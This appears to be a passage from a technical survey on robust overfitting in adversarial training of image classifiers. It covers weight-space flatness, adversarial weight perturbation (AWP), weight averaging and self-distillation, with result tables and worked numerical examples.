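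They applied both measures to ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 in many ways. The table lists some of these networks with their robust accuracies under AutoAttack. AutoAugment is a set of automatically chosen image distortions, weight clipping limits the size of each weight, and Entropy-SGD is an optimizer designed to find flat regions. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) trains a network to withstand small harmful changes to its weights.

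| Training method | Test accuracy, final | Test accuracy, early-stopped | Training accuracy, final | Rise in loss, average | Rise in loss, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 51.1% | 51.1% | 56.8% | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| AutoAugment | 46.0% | 46.5% | 52.1% | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| AWP | 45.7% | 46.4% | 56.9% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Label noise | 43.8% | 44.5% | 70.0% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Weight clipping | 43.5% | 43.5% | 61.0% | 0.41 | 4.57 |
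| TRADES | 43.3% | 46.6% | 84.2% | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| Entropy-SGD | 41.4% | 43.1% | 53.9% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| SiLU activation | 40.0% | 46.3% | 94.4% | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| MART | 39.0% | 45.3% | 79.2% | 0.73 | 3.17 |
| Label smoothing | 38.8% | 46.0% | 92.0% | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| PGD training | 37.2% | 45.4% | 89.3% | 1.21 | 6.48 |

Networks with high final accuracy generally have flatter surfaces. Across all the networks, the correlation between the average rise and the loss on attacked test images was 0.85. For the worst-case rise it was only 0.54, although that measure is closer to what AWP is designed to reduce. Stutz and colleagues point out that the worst-case measure depends more on the choice of ξ, which makes it harder to compare across methods.

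However, the flattest network isn't the most robust. Entropy-SGD has the smallest average rise in loss but is less accurate than TRADES, whose average rise is twice as large. SiLU networks are sharper than PGD-trained ones by the average measure, flatter by the worst-case measure, and slightly more accurate. A smooth activation function therefore doesn't guarantee a flat loss surface in weight space.

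Most of the differences in accuracy also disappear with early stopping. AWP finishes 8.5 points ahead of PGD training but is only 1.0 point ahead when both stop early. Stutz and colleagues tested on 1,000 images, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Given this error, extra data is the only method in the table that is clearly ahead of early-stopped PGD training. Flatness distinguishes networks that have overfitted from those that haven't, but these results don't show that it predicts how high robust accuracy will peak.

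The high correlation may also be partly due to the network's confidence. With ten classes, a network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of 2.3. During robust overfitting, the loss on attacked test images reached about 4 because the network was confidently wrong on many of them. Making the network less confident lowers this loss without correcting its answers, and can also make the loss less sensitive to changes in the weights. Label smoothing, which discourages confidence, nearly halved the average rise but improved final accuracy by only 1.6 points.

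### Does sharpness cause the fall?

Early stopping is a problem for the simplest version of the flatness hypothesis, which is that a flatter loss surface gives higher robust test accuracy. Wu and colleagues compared several methods, including TRADES and MART, and found that early stopping gave the flattest surface and the smallest gap between robust training and test accuracy, but not the highest robust test accuracy. The gap is small only because training accuracy is still low, so they conclude that flatness helps only if the network also fits the training images well.

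Dong and colleagues tried a harder test, comparing networks trained on true labels with networks trained on random ones. A measure that explains generalization should clearly separate the two, because a network that has memorized random labels can't generalize. Two measures of weight size failed, as did the curvature of the loss with respect to the input, because all three could be lower for the networks trained on random labels. The flatness of the loss with respect to the weights was more reliable. This is good evidence that flatness is related to generalization, but the two kinds of network also differ in many other ways.

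A much larger comparison found little evidence that flatter networks have smaller robust generalization gaps. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, varying eight settings that included the architecture, the training method, the batch size and the use of AWP. They ranked the networks by various measures and by the size of the gap. A positive Kendall coefficient between the rankings would mean that sharper networks tended to have larger gaps. The coefficient was −0.36 for Stutz and colleagues' average measure and close to zero or negative for most other measures of flatness.

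The choice of networks probably explains much of the negative coefficient. Some of the 1,344 networks had ordinary training, which leaves robust accuracy near zero on both training and test images, so the gap between the two is tiny however sharp the loss surface is. When Kim and colleagues kept only the networks with a fairly low loss on attacked training images, the coefficient weakened to −0.15, which still does not show the expected relationship.

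Among the better-fitted networks trained without early stopping, those with sharper surfaces even had smaller gaps. But that result uses sharpness on clean images, and Stutz and colleagues had warned against expecting this to track robustness. Flatter networks tended to have higher robust test accuracy, with a coefficient of −0.42 between the average rise and accuracy, as Stutz and colleagues' results would suggest.

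Zhang (2021), in *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, found that changing the optimizer in ordinary training can break the correlation between flatness and generalization. Flatness may therefore be a useful sign of overfitting within one training run but a poor way to compare networks from different runs.

### Adversarial training and sharpness

Adversarial training can itself make the surface sharper. Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, studied a linear classifier with two classes and an l-2 attack. If η is the perturbation of an image and $w^*$ the trained weights, the nonzero eigenvalues of their Hessian all equal

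$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_n \frac{\|\eta_n\|}{\|w^*\|}$$

A larger perturbation therefore means more curvature. But the proof assumes that the loss gradient is zero for each image separately, with the weights satisfying $w^*/\|w^*\| = y_n x_n/\|\eta_n\|$. The left side has length one, so the perturbation must be as long as the image. It also points in the opposite direction to the image, so the attacked image is all zeros. No realistic perturbation budget allows that, so the theorem has little bearing on attacks that leave an image recognizable.

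The experiments are more convincing. On MNIST images of 0s and 1s, the eigenvalues grew almost linearly with the budget, and random noise of the same size barely sharpened the surface. Yet the classifier hardly overfitted. At every l-2 budget, its robust accuracy was above 99% and no lower on test images than on training images, so a sharper surface is evidently not enough to cause robust overfitting.

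With a ResNet-18, sharpness and the gap did grow together:

| Training budget | CIFAR-10, training | CIFAR-10, test | Gap in points | SVHN, gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.00% | 93.89% | 5.11 | 3.87 |
| 4/255 | 81.90% | 69.73% | 12.17 | 10.01 |
| 8/255 | 63.81% | 50.98% | 12.83 | 19.14 |
| 12/255 | 50.83% | 36.69% | 14.14 | 27.65 |
| 16/255 | 47.56% | 25.61% | 21.95 | 31.34 |

Yamada and colleagues conclude that adversarial training needs flatter solutions. The figures are compatible with that, but a larger perturbation budget also makes the images harder to fit and their labels less accurate, and any of these changes could widen the gap.

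### The PAC-Bayes argument

Wu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect flat solutions to generalize. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a network whose weights are partly random. Before seeing the data, one chooses a distribution $P$ over possible weights, called the prior. After training, one adds random noise $u$ to the trained weights θ. Let $R$ be the expected error rate under attack on new images, and let ρ now be the error rate on the $n$ attacked training images. With probability at least $1-\alpha$,

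$$\mathbb{E}_u[R(\theta+u)] \le \rho(\theta) + \big\{\mathbb{E}_u[\rho(\theta+u)]-\rho(\theta)\big\} + 4\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\theta+u\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{2n}{\alpha}\Big)}$$

In words, the error on new images is at most the training error, plus the rise in training error when noise moves the weights, plus a penalty for how far the trained weights lie from the prior. The term in braces is the average measure of flatness, applied to errors instead of the loss. (Wu and colleagues' first statement of the bound divides only the KL term by $n$, but their next line divides both terms.)

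The step from this bound to flatness is heuristic. To treat the last term as a constant, Wu and colleagues give the prior and the noise a standard deviation of $c\|\theta\|$, proportional to the size of the trained weights. But that size depends on the training data, and the theorem requires a prior that doesn't, as Xu and Zhang state explicitly in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024). Fixing a range of possible standard deviations in advance and making the bound hold for all of them solves this problem and loosens the bound only slightly.

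A more serious problem is that the constant last term is too large for the bound to guarantee anything. With this choice, the KL term is $1/(2c^2)$, though Wu and colleagues write $1/(2c)$. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the length of the noise vector is about 3,300 times $c\|\theta\|$. Even if the noise is half as long as the weight vector, the last term is about 85 for 50,000 training images, while an error rate can't exceed 1.

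The bound contains the average loss over random changes to the weights, whereas AWP minimizes the loss at the worst change. The maximum is at least as large as the average over the same set of changes, so making the maximum small also makes the average small. Minimizing the maximum may be far from necessary, though, because random and worst-case changes have such different effects. The argument makes flatness reasonable to try, but only experiments can show whether it works.

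### The AWP algorithm

AWP adds a second attack to adversarial training, this time on the weights:

$$\min_\theta \max_v \rho(\theta+v), \qquad \|v_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\| \text{ for every layer } l$$

The number γ is a perturbation budget for the weights, usually around 0.005, or half a per cent of each layer's size. One training step goes as follows:

1. Attack each image in the batch with PGD, using the current weights.
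2. Compute the gradient of the batch's average loss with respect to the weights. Move each layer uphill along its part of the gradient, by at most γ times the norm of its weights.
3. Compute the gradient again at the moved weights, on the same attacked images.
4. Move the weights back to where they were, and update them with the gradient from step 3.

As an example, suppose a model has one weight *w* and takes a single number *x* as input. Its score for the correct class is *wx*, and its loss is log(1 + e^(−*wx*)). Let *w* = 2 and *x* = 1, with an input budget of 0.25, a learning rate of 0.5 and γ = 0.1. This γ is much larger than usual, to make the effect visible.

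The attack lowers *x* to 0.75, which gives a score of 1.5 and a loss of 0.201. The gradient with respect to *w* is −0.137, so lowering *w* raises the loss. The second attack lowers *w* by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, to 1.8, where the loss is 0.230 and the gradient is −0.154. The weight then returns to 2, and the update uses the gradient from 1.8 to raise it to 2 + 0.5 × 0.154 = 2.077. Ordinary adversarial training would have raised it to 2.068.

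With a single easy image, AWP only makes the step slightly longer. The difference matters when training could reach either a sharp or a flat solution, like the two in the opening example. If their weights are about 10 and γ is 0.01, the second attack can move each weight by 0.1. The loss AWP minimizes is then 0.60 at the sharp solution and 0.17 at the flat one, so AWP favours the flat solution, even though ordinary adversarial training would favour the sharp one.

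AWP adds one gradient computation per batch to the eleven in the standard set-up, and Wu and colleagues measured about 8% extra training time. Taking five or ten steps on the weights instead of one made almost no difference, nor did alternating several times between attacking the images and attacking the weights.

### Results

Wu and colleagues compared PGD training with and without AWP on three datasets, training a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs. They measured robust accuracy under 20-step PGD and averaged it over five runs.

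| Dataset and norm | PGD training, best → final | With AWP, best → final | Final clean accuracy, without → with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, l-infinity | 53.36% → 44.49% | 59.12% → 55.87% | 89.85% → 92.59% |
| SVHN, l-2 | 66.87% → 65.03% | 72.57% → 67.73% | 93.25% → 95.22% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 52.79% → 44.44% | 55.39% → 54.73% | 84.56% → 81.11% |
| CIFAR-10, l-2 | 69.15% → 65.93% | 72.69% → 72.08% | 88.96% → 89.71% |
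| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 27.22% → 20.82% | 30.71% → 30.28% | 54.61% → 54.39% |
| CIFAR-100, l-2 | 41.33% → 35.27% | 45.60% → 44.66% | 60.50% → 64.40% |

AWP raised robust accuracy at both checkpoints in all six cases. On CIFAR-10 under the l-infinity norm, it also cut the fall after the peak from 8.35 points to 0.66, but lowered clean accuracy by about 3.5 points. Robust overfitting almost disappeared on the two CIFAR datasets but not on SVHN, where the fall under the l-2 norm grew from 1.84 points to 4.84, although final robust accuracy was still higher with AWP. The paper gives γ as both 0.01 and 0.005 for the same CIFAR-10 figures, which matters to anyone trying to reproduce them.

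Peak accuracy is also higher under AutoAttack. The next table shows the highest accuracies Wu and colleagues measured for Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10. The last two methods use additional data. One pre-trains the network on it, and the other adds unlabelled images to TRADES.

| Training method | AutoAttack, without → with AWP | Gain in points | Clean accuracy, without → with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 52.60% → 54.04% | 1.44 | 86.07% → 85.57% |
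| TRADES | 53.08% → 56.17% | 3.09 | 84.65% → 85.36% |
| MART | 51.10% → 54.23% | 3.13 | 84.17% → 84.43% |
| Pre-training | 54.92% → 57.39% | 2.47 | 87.89% → 88.33% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 59.53% → 60.05% | 0.52 | 89.69% → 88.25% |

In 2020, these networks ranked first on the AutoAttack leaderboard with and without additional data. The gain was smallest for the network trained on extra images. Stutz and colleagues also found unusually flat surfaces after training with extra images, so AWP may have had less to improve.

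### Random directions and large perturbations

Random weight perturbations are a natural control for AWP. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, they hardly improved robust test accuracy when γ, the size of the perturbation relative to the weights, was 0.3 or less. They flattened the loss surface only at γ = 0.6 and above, and matching the flatness that AWP achieved at γ = 0.005 required γ = 1. By then the network could no longer fit the attacked training images, and robust test accuracy had fallen.

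This is largely because, in a space with millions of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A random change therefore has to be very large to have the same effect as a small one along the gradient. The control also shows that two networks can have equally flat loss surfaces and very different robustness.

Too large a budget γ does similar harm in AWP itself. For PGD training and TRADES, values between 0.001 and 0.005 gave notable gains. Of the settings Wu and colleagues tried, 0.02 gave the flattest surface and the smallest gap, but robust accuracy was lower on both training and test images. As with early stopping, a small gap did not help when the network had learned too little.

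AWP is still the best evidence that flatness matters, because it changes the training objective instead of only measuring the flatness of the trained network. But it also changes how closely the network fits the training data. In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, the network trained with AWP classified 56.9% of the attacked training images correctly, compared with 89.3% for PGD training. AWP may therefore work mainly by stopping the network from fitting hard examples too closely, with the flatter loss surface as a by-product.

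Yu and colleagues' MLCAT supports the same conclusion, since it succeeds when it perturbs the weights only to raise small losses. AWP also has to be strong enough to limit the fit. Stutz and colleagues found that robust overfitting returned when the weight perturbation was too small.

### Later developments

AWP has become a standard component of robust training. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) describes it in work on fine-tuning models that link images and text. *SAFE* (2026) applies it to brain–computer interfaces, using a setup in which several devices train a shared model without pooling their data, and each device perturbs its own copy of the weights.

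Choosing the size of the perturbation remains difficult. Xu and Zhang's analysis suggests that AWP reduces the gap by suppressing the largest curvatures, and can suppress them too much. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) trains networks to keep working when hardware faults or noise corrupt their weights. It uses sharpness-aware minimization, which, like AWP, moves the weights to increase the loss, but doesn't attack the images. This worked better than random perturbation when the corruption was small, but worked poorly when it was large because the gradients became too small to train on. Adjusting the perturbation as the loss surface changed during training gave better results.

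Flatness can also be a problem, because it can hide a collapse in robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) finds that the training loss is nearly flat between the robust weights and the collapsed ones, so it barely shows the drift from one to the other. The paper's remedy is to measure robustness during training and reset the weights towards their running average when robustness drops. Pulling them towards the average continuously, even with moderate strength, ruined training. Weight averaging can also be used in a different way, to reach flat solutions.

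## Weight averaging and self-distillation

Researchers have used both weight averaging and soft labels against robust overfitting. Each training batch pushes the weights in a slightly different direction, so they keep moving around a good solution without settling on it. Averaging the weights over many steps cancels much of this movement, and the average often lies in a flatter part of the loss surface. Soft labels replace one-hot labels and smooth the training targets by spreading the probability over several classes.

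### Averaging the weights

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which Izmailov and colleagues proposed in 2018, counts every saved set of weights equally. If $\bar\theta_n$ is the average of the first $n$ sets, adding another gives

$$\bar\theta_{n+1} = \frac{n\,\bar\theta_n + \theta_{n+1}}{n+1}$$

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) continues training from the latest weights and uses the averaged weights only for testing. According to AI-Scholar's *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression*, SWA began as a way to approximate an ensemble with less computation, since an ensemble has to run several networks on every image.

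The exponential moving average (EMA) gives recent weights more influence. *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2026) defines it by

$$\bar\theta_k = \beta\,\bar\theta_{k-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_k$$

where β is the decay rate. The weights from $j$ steps ago count for a share $(1-\beta)\beta^j$. With β = 0.999, the last 1,000 steps make up 63% of the average and the last 3,000 make up 95%. An epoch on CIFAR-10 has 391 batches of 128 images, so 1,000 steps are about two and a half epochs. With β = 0.995, the corresponding figure is 200 steps, or half an epoch.

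The length of this window matters for robust overfitting. If training ends at epoch 200, an SWA average of weights saved once per epoch since epoch 100 takes half its value from epochs before 150. An EMA with β = 0.999 takes only 2% from epochs before 190, so it retains almost nothing from the period of peak robustness and overfits along with the network. That may be why running averages didn't protect the ResNet-18s of Wang and colleagues from robust overfitting.

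Batch normalization complicates weight averaging. Batch normalization layers rescale each channel to mean zero and variance one, using the current batch's mean and variance in training and values stored during training in testing. The stored values don't fit the averaged weights, because the network never processed a training batch with those weights.

Averaging the stored batch-normalization statistics along with the weights can give the averaged network the wrong statistics. Suppose a channel equals $x_1$ in one saved network and $x_2$ in another, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and have variance 1. Both networks store a variance of 1, so the average is also 1, but the averaged network computes $(x_1+x_2)/2$, which has a variance of 0.5. The usual solution is to run training images through the averaged network and measure the statistics again. After adversarial training, this requires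 choosing between clean and attacked images, since their statistics can differ.

### Soft labels from a teacher

Distillation trains one network, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher has the same architecture as the student or is an average of the student itself. If the teacher's logits are $z_j$, the soft label $q$ and the student's loss are

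$$q_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}, \qquad \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\; \lambda q + (1-\lambda)\,y\big)$$

The temperature $T$ controls how soft the label is, and the mixing weight λ sets how much of the target comes from the teacher instead of the one-hot label $y$. Suppose the teacher's logits for a photograph of a cat are 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "ship". At $T = 1$ the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At $T = 2$ they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and mixing them equally with the one-hot label gives a target of 0.83, 0.12 and 0.05.

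*Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2021) combines distillation with SWA. When the student is a ResNet-18, its two teachers are also ResNet-18s. One is the checkpoint with the highest clean accuracy from ordinary training, and the other is the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy from adversarial training. The student's loss is a weighted sum of the usual loss on attacked images and one distillation loss for each teacher.

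Chen and colleagues tested the combination on five datasets, with PGD training, TRADES and FGSM training, and under both the l-infinity and l-2 norms. Clean accuracy rose by 3.72 to 6.68 points and robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03. The ordinary teacher is a likely reason clean accuracy gained so much more. The method requires training two other networks first.

Dong, Liu and Shang isolated the effect of distillation by using only a robust teacher and no weight averaging. They compared the fixed settings that Chen and colleagues suggested, $T = 2$ and λ = 0.5, with settings tuned for each dataset. They chose the tuned settings whose soft labels gave the highest likelihood to the true labels of attacked validation images. On CIFAR-10 these were $T = 1.47$ and λ = 0.8. The table shows percentage accuracy under AutoAttack at the best and final checkpoints. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of small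 photographs.

| Dataset | One-hot labels | Fixed settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35 → 41.42 | 48.76 → 46.33 | 49.05 → 48.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79 → 19.75 | 25.77 → 23.58 | 26.36 → 26.24 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 17.20 → 15.40 | 17.86 → 17.18 | 18.29 → 18.39 |

With tuned settings, the fall almost disappears on all three datasets. The fixed settings leave a fall of 2.43 points on CIFAR-10, perhaps because half of every target is still the one-hot label, which gives the true class a probability of at least 0.5 even when the teacher assigns it very little.

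Dong, Liu and Shang justify the temperature with a theorem. For an attacked image that the teacher classifies correctly, some temperature brings the soft label at least as close to the true label distribution as the teacher's unscaled output. As stated, the theorem is trivial because $T = 1$ leaves the output unchanged, but the proof establishes the more useful result that a suitable temperature makes the soft label at least as close to the true distribution as the one-hot label. That temperature can differ from image to image, but on synthetic data with known label distributions, nearly all images had the same best settings.

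### Temporal ensembling

A network's own earlier predictions can take the place of a teacher. Dong and colleagues added temporal ensembling, a technique from semi-supervised learning, to adversarial training. For each training image $x_i$, the method keeps a running average $p_i$ of the network's predictions on the clean image, updated once per epoch:

$$p_i \leftarrow 0.9\,p_i + 0.1\,f_\theta(x_i)$$

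The loss on the attacked image then has a second term:

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big) + w\,\big\|f_\theta(x_i+\delta) - \hat p_i\big\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is $p_i$ rescaled to sum to one. The weight $w$ rises gradually to 30, so the network can fit easy images with their one-hot labels first. The attack raises both terms together.

At full strength, the penalty far outweighs what the network can gain from overconfidence. Suppose the running average is 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". If the network moves its prediction on the attacked image from 0.7 to 0.95 for "cat", the cross-entropy falls by 0.31 but the penalty rises by 3.75. The average reflects only about the last ten epochs, but it can stay uncertain for much longer than that because the penalty has already made the predictions in it less confident.

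Dong and colleagues compared temporal ensembling with other methods on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and the standard 200-epoch schedule. Like temporal ensembling, self-adaptive training uses the network's earlier predictions, but it uses them to change the targets instead of adding a penalty. All accuracies are in per cent.

| Method | Clean, best → final | 10-step PGD, best → final | Fall in points | AutoAttack, best → final | Fall in points |
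|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.75 → 84.82 | 52.64 → 44.92 | 7.72 | 47.74 → 41.84 | 5.90 |
| Label smoothing | 82.68 → 85.16 | 53.70 → 48.90 | 4.80 | 49.02 → 44.39 | 4.63 |
| Self-adaptive training | 82.81 → 81.86 | 53.81 → 53.31 | 0.50 | 50.21 → 49.73 | 0.48 |
| Chen and colleagues' combination | 84.84 → 85.26 | 54.89 → 53.80 | 1.09 | 50.42 → 49.83 | 0.59 |
| Temporal ensembling | 82.35 → 82.79 | 55.79 → 54.83 | 0.96 | 50.59 → 49.62 | 0.97 |

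Dong and colleagues conclude that their method is the most robust, which holds under PGD but not under AutoAttack, where it scores slightly below both self-adaptive training and Chen and colleagues' combination. The three are within 0.4 points of each other at either checkpoint, too close to rank from single runs. The combination raised peak clean accuracy by only 1.09 points in this comparison, far less than Chen and colleagues reported, so the gain may depend on the settings or the baseline.

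Temporal ensembling had a larger effect on SVHN. Peak accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.61% to 51.44%, and the drop after the peak shrank from 8.37 points to 0.83.

### An averaged network as the teacher

Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, use weight averaging to produce the soft labels. The teacher is an EMA of the student with a decay of 0.995. For each training image, the method computes a new target in three steps:

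1. The averaged network classifies the clean image, and a temperature softens its output into probabilities $q$. On CIFAR-10, the temperature falls from 2.5 to 2 during training, because the teacher's early predictions are unreliable.
2. The mixing weight λ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 as the teacher improves. If the teacher gets the image wrong, the method lowers λ for that image by the difference between the probabilities of the predicted class and the true class.
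3. The target is λ$q$ + (1 − λ)$y$. Both the attack and the weight update use it.

The second step guarantees the true class has the highest probability in the target. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the averaged network assigns a cat photograph probabilities of 0.5 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat". Without the correction, the target would be 0.45 for "dog" and 0.37 for "cat". The correction lowers λ to 0.7, which gives 0.35 for "dog" and 0.51 for "cat".

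The method needs no previously trained teacher and adds only one forward pass per batch. An epoch with a ResNet-18 took 83 seconds with the method, 81 without it, and 92 with AWP. On CIFAR-10, the method raised peak accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.81% to 50.38% and reduced the later drop from 5.62 points to 3.20. The gain at the peak is unlikely to be chance, since accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack averaged 2.3 points above PGD training over five runs, with a standard deviation below 0.2 points.

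However, more than half of the fall remains. One plausible reason is that the teacher's average covers only about half an epoch, so the teacher starts memorizing the training images soon after the student does. A fixed teacher saved at its peak doesn't have this problem.

Wu, Wang and Chen also tested the averaged network itself. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy (%) at the best checkpoint and separates the effect of averaging from that of the soft labels.

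| Training method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 48.81 | 52.12 | 24.95 | 28.45 |
| Averaging | 49.93 | 53.97 | 26.27 | 30.22 |
| Soft labels | 50.38 | 53.25 | 26.87 | 29.35 |
| Averaging and soft labels | 50.85 | 54.10 | 27.51 | 30.46 |
| Averaging and AWP | 50.72 | 55.01 | 27.36 | 30.73 |
| All three | 51.18 | 55.26 | 28.50 | 31.60 |

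On the larger network, averaging alone does better than the soft labels, and adding the soft labels to averaging gains only 0.13 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.24 on CIFAR-100. The gains from averaging, soft labels and AWP overlap, perhaps because all three limit how closely the network fits its training images. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, using all three gave 50.59%, slightly worse than the 51.25% from averaging and AWP without the soft labels.

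This overlap also affects a comparison with other distillation methods on CIFAR-100. Wu, Wang and Chen report 28.50% for their method with averaging and AWP included, against 26.70% for the best competitor, RSLAD. Soft labels alone reached 26.87%, about the same as RSLAD.

### A higher peak or a smaller fall

Smoothing the targets does both. The next table shows each method's gain over PGD training, in points of accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Every comparison uses a ResNet-18 and the baseline from the same paper.

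| Method | Gain at the best checkpoint | Gain at the final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 1.28 | 2.55 |
| Annealing self-distillation | 1.57 | 3.99 |
| Self-distillation with tuned settings | 1.70 | 7.38 |
| Self-adaptive training | 2.47 | 7.89 |
| Chen and colleagues' combination | 2.68 | 7.99 |
| Temporal ensembling | 2.85 | 7.78 |

Most of the improvement from combining weight averaging and self-distillation at the end of training comes from avoiding the fall in robust accuracy, which early stopping also does without extra training. Compared with an early-stopped network, the combination gains 1.3 to 2.9 points. Weight averaging alone raises peak robust accuracy by a similar amount, 1.1 to 1.9 points on CIFAR-10, but results from Wang and colleagues suggest that a running average does little to prevent the fall.

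### Why robust teachers can fail

A poor choice of teacher can undo the benefit of distillation. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) used only clean images to train students to match an adversarially trained teacher. The student's robust accuracy was nearly 40% when the teacher came from epoch 20 and 0% when it came from epoch 200. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung report a similar pattern for students trained on attacked images. A self-teacher from the best checkpoint reduced robust overfitting, but one from the last checkpoint made it worse. Even very robust external teachers sometimes caused severe overfitting.

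Lee and Chung blame training images that the student can't learn to classify robustly. To find them, they trained 60 networks of each architecture on CIFAR-10, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and selected the images that all 60 misclassified under attack at their peaks. There were 8,979 such images for MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WRN-34-10. Since larger networks can learn many of these images, wrong labels can't be the main reason smaller ones fail on them.

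They explain the harm with a model of a two-layer network and two classes. Each training example consists of several patches, one carrying a signal and the others containing random noise. In most examples, the signal is a feature that the student can learn. In a few, it is a feature that the student can't represent at all. Training then goes as follows:

1. The student learns the first feature, and its loss on most examples becomes small.
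2. The loss on the few remaining examples stays high. With one-hot labels, the student can reduce it only by memorizing the noise in those examples.
3. An attack on a new example can imitate the memorized noise and overwhelm the feature that the student learned correctly.

A teacher can prevent the second step if its predictions are uncertain. Let $z$ be the student's logit for the correct class and $p$ the probability the teacher assigns to that class. The derivative of the loss with respect to $z$ is $\sigma(z) - p$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. For an example that the student can't classify, $z$ is about 0 and $\sigma(z)$ is about 0.5. If $p$ is also 0.5, the derivative is about zero, so the loss doesn't push the student to memorize the example. If $p$ is 0.99, the derivative is about −0.49, almost the same as the −0.5 from a one-hot label.

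Lee and Chung prove that with an uncertain teacher, the student's error under attack on new, learnable examples approaches zero. With a confident teacher or one-hot labels, a handful of unlearnable examples is enough to raise that error to at least about one half, no better than guessing.

The theorems require conditions that real training doesn't meet. The number of input dimensions must grow at least as fast as the square of the number of training examples. For 50,000 images, that means on the order of 2.5 billion dimensions, but a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072. The guarantee for the uncertain teacher also covers only a limited training time, though this is long enough for memorization to occur in the other cases.

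A more worrying restriction is that the training attack can change only the signal patch, while the test attack can change everything. Lee and Chung argue that failure in such an idealized setting shows that the teacher's labels cause it. But a training attack that could also change the noise might teach the student not to rely on the noise, so the restriction could make failure more likely.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 are closer to practice. They trained ResNet-18s on learnable images and replaced up to 20% of the images with unlearnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images grew, PGD training and distillation from a confident teacher overfitted more, while robust accuracy with an uncertain teacher remained stable. The student trained with the uncertain teacher never reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, as one would expect if it was not fitting the unlearnable ones.

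On the full dataset, they compared the same two teachers across five distillation methods. They measured each teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable images by the entropy of its predictions, which is 0 for complete certainty and 2.30 when all ten classes are equally likely.

| Teacher | Entropy | Student's final accuracy under AutoAttack, average | Fall after the peak, average |
|---|---|---|---|
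| WRN-70-16 trained with 100 million generated images | 0.059 | 40.68% | 7.23 points |
| WRN-34-20 trained with low-temperature distillation | 1.882 | 50.59% | 0.53 points |

The choice of teacher mattered far more than the choice of distillation method. But the two teachers differ in size, training data and training method as well as entropy, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of entropy. The higher-entropy teacher comes from *LTD* (2021), which trains on soft labels, using separate fixed temperatures for teacher and student. Better evidence comes from a larger set of public networks, in which teachers with higher entropy on the unlearnable images tended to have more robust students. The teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack was negatively correlated with the student's, so choosing the most robust teacher would have been a poor rule. One PGD-trained network is enough to identify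 an approximate set of unlearnable images for the entropy criterion.

*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) also traces overfitting in students to overconfident soft labels. It keeps the confident teacher but gives more weight to the attacked images where the teacher's guidance is still useful. This greatly reduced the fall in robust accuracy.

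### Correcting noise or limiting confidence

Soft labels might work because they are closer to the true label probabilities of attacked images, or just because they stop the network from becoming too confident. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Soften to Defend*, favour the first explanation and link robust overfitting to excessive memorization of noisy labels. When Dong, Liu and Shang tuned their settings, the soft labels that best predicted the validation labels also best prevented overfitting. This seems to support the first explanation too, but the second predicts the same result, because likelihood penalizes overconfidence as well as wrong probabilities.

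Limiting confidence equally on all images, as label smoothing does, isn't enough to prevent robust overfitting. With label smoothing, accuracy under AutoAttack still fell by 4.63 points, compared with less than one point for the methods with image-specific targets. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* also reports higher robust accuracy when target softening is concentrated on hard images than when the same average amount is spread over all images.

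In the teacher study, labels from a large and very robust teacher led to about as much overfitting as one-hot labels usually do. This is evidence against the simplest version of the noise explanation, in which soft labels help only by being more accurate, because such a teacher should provide some of the most accurate labels. A confident label can be correct and still do harm if the student can fit it only by memorizing the image. However, the true label probabilities of attacked images are unknown, so the large teacher may be overconfident.

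Soft labels most plausibly work mainly by reducing confidence on the images that a particular network can't learn. A direct test would be to keep the teacher's probability for each image's true class and shuffle the remaining probabilities among the wrong classes. If the shuffled labels prevented robust overfitting as well as the originals, then how the teacher divides probability among the wrong classes would hardly matter.

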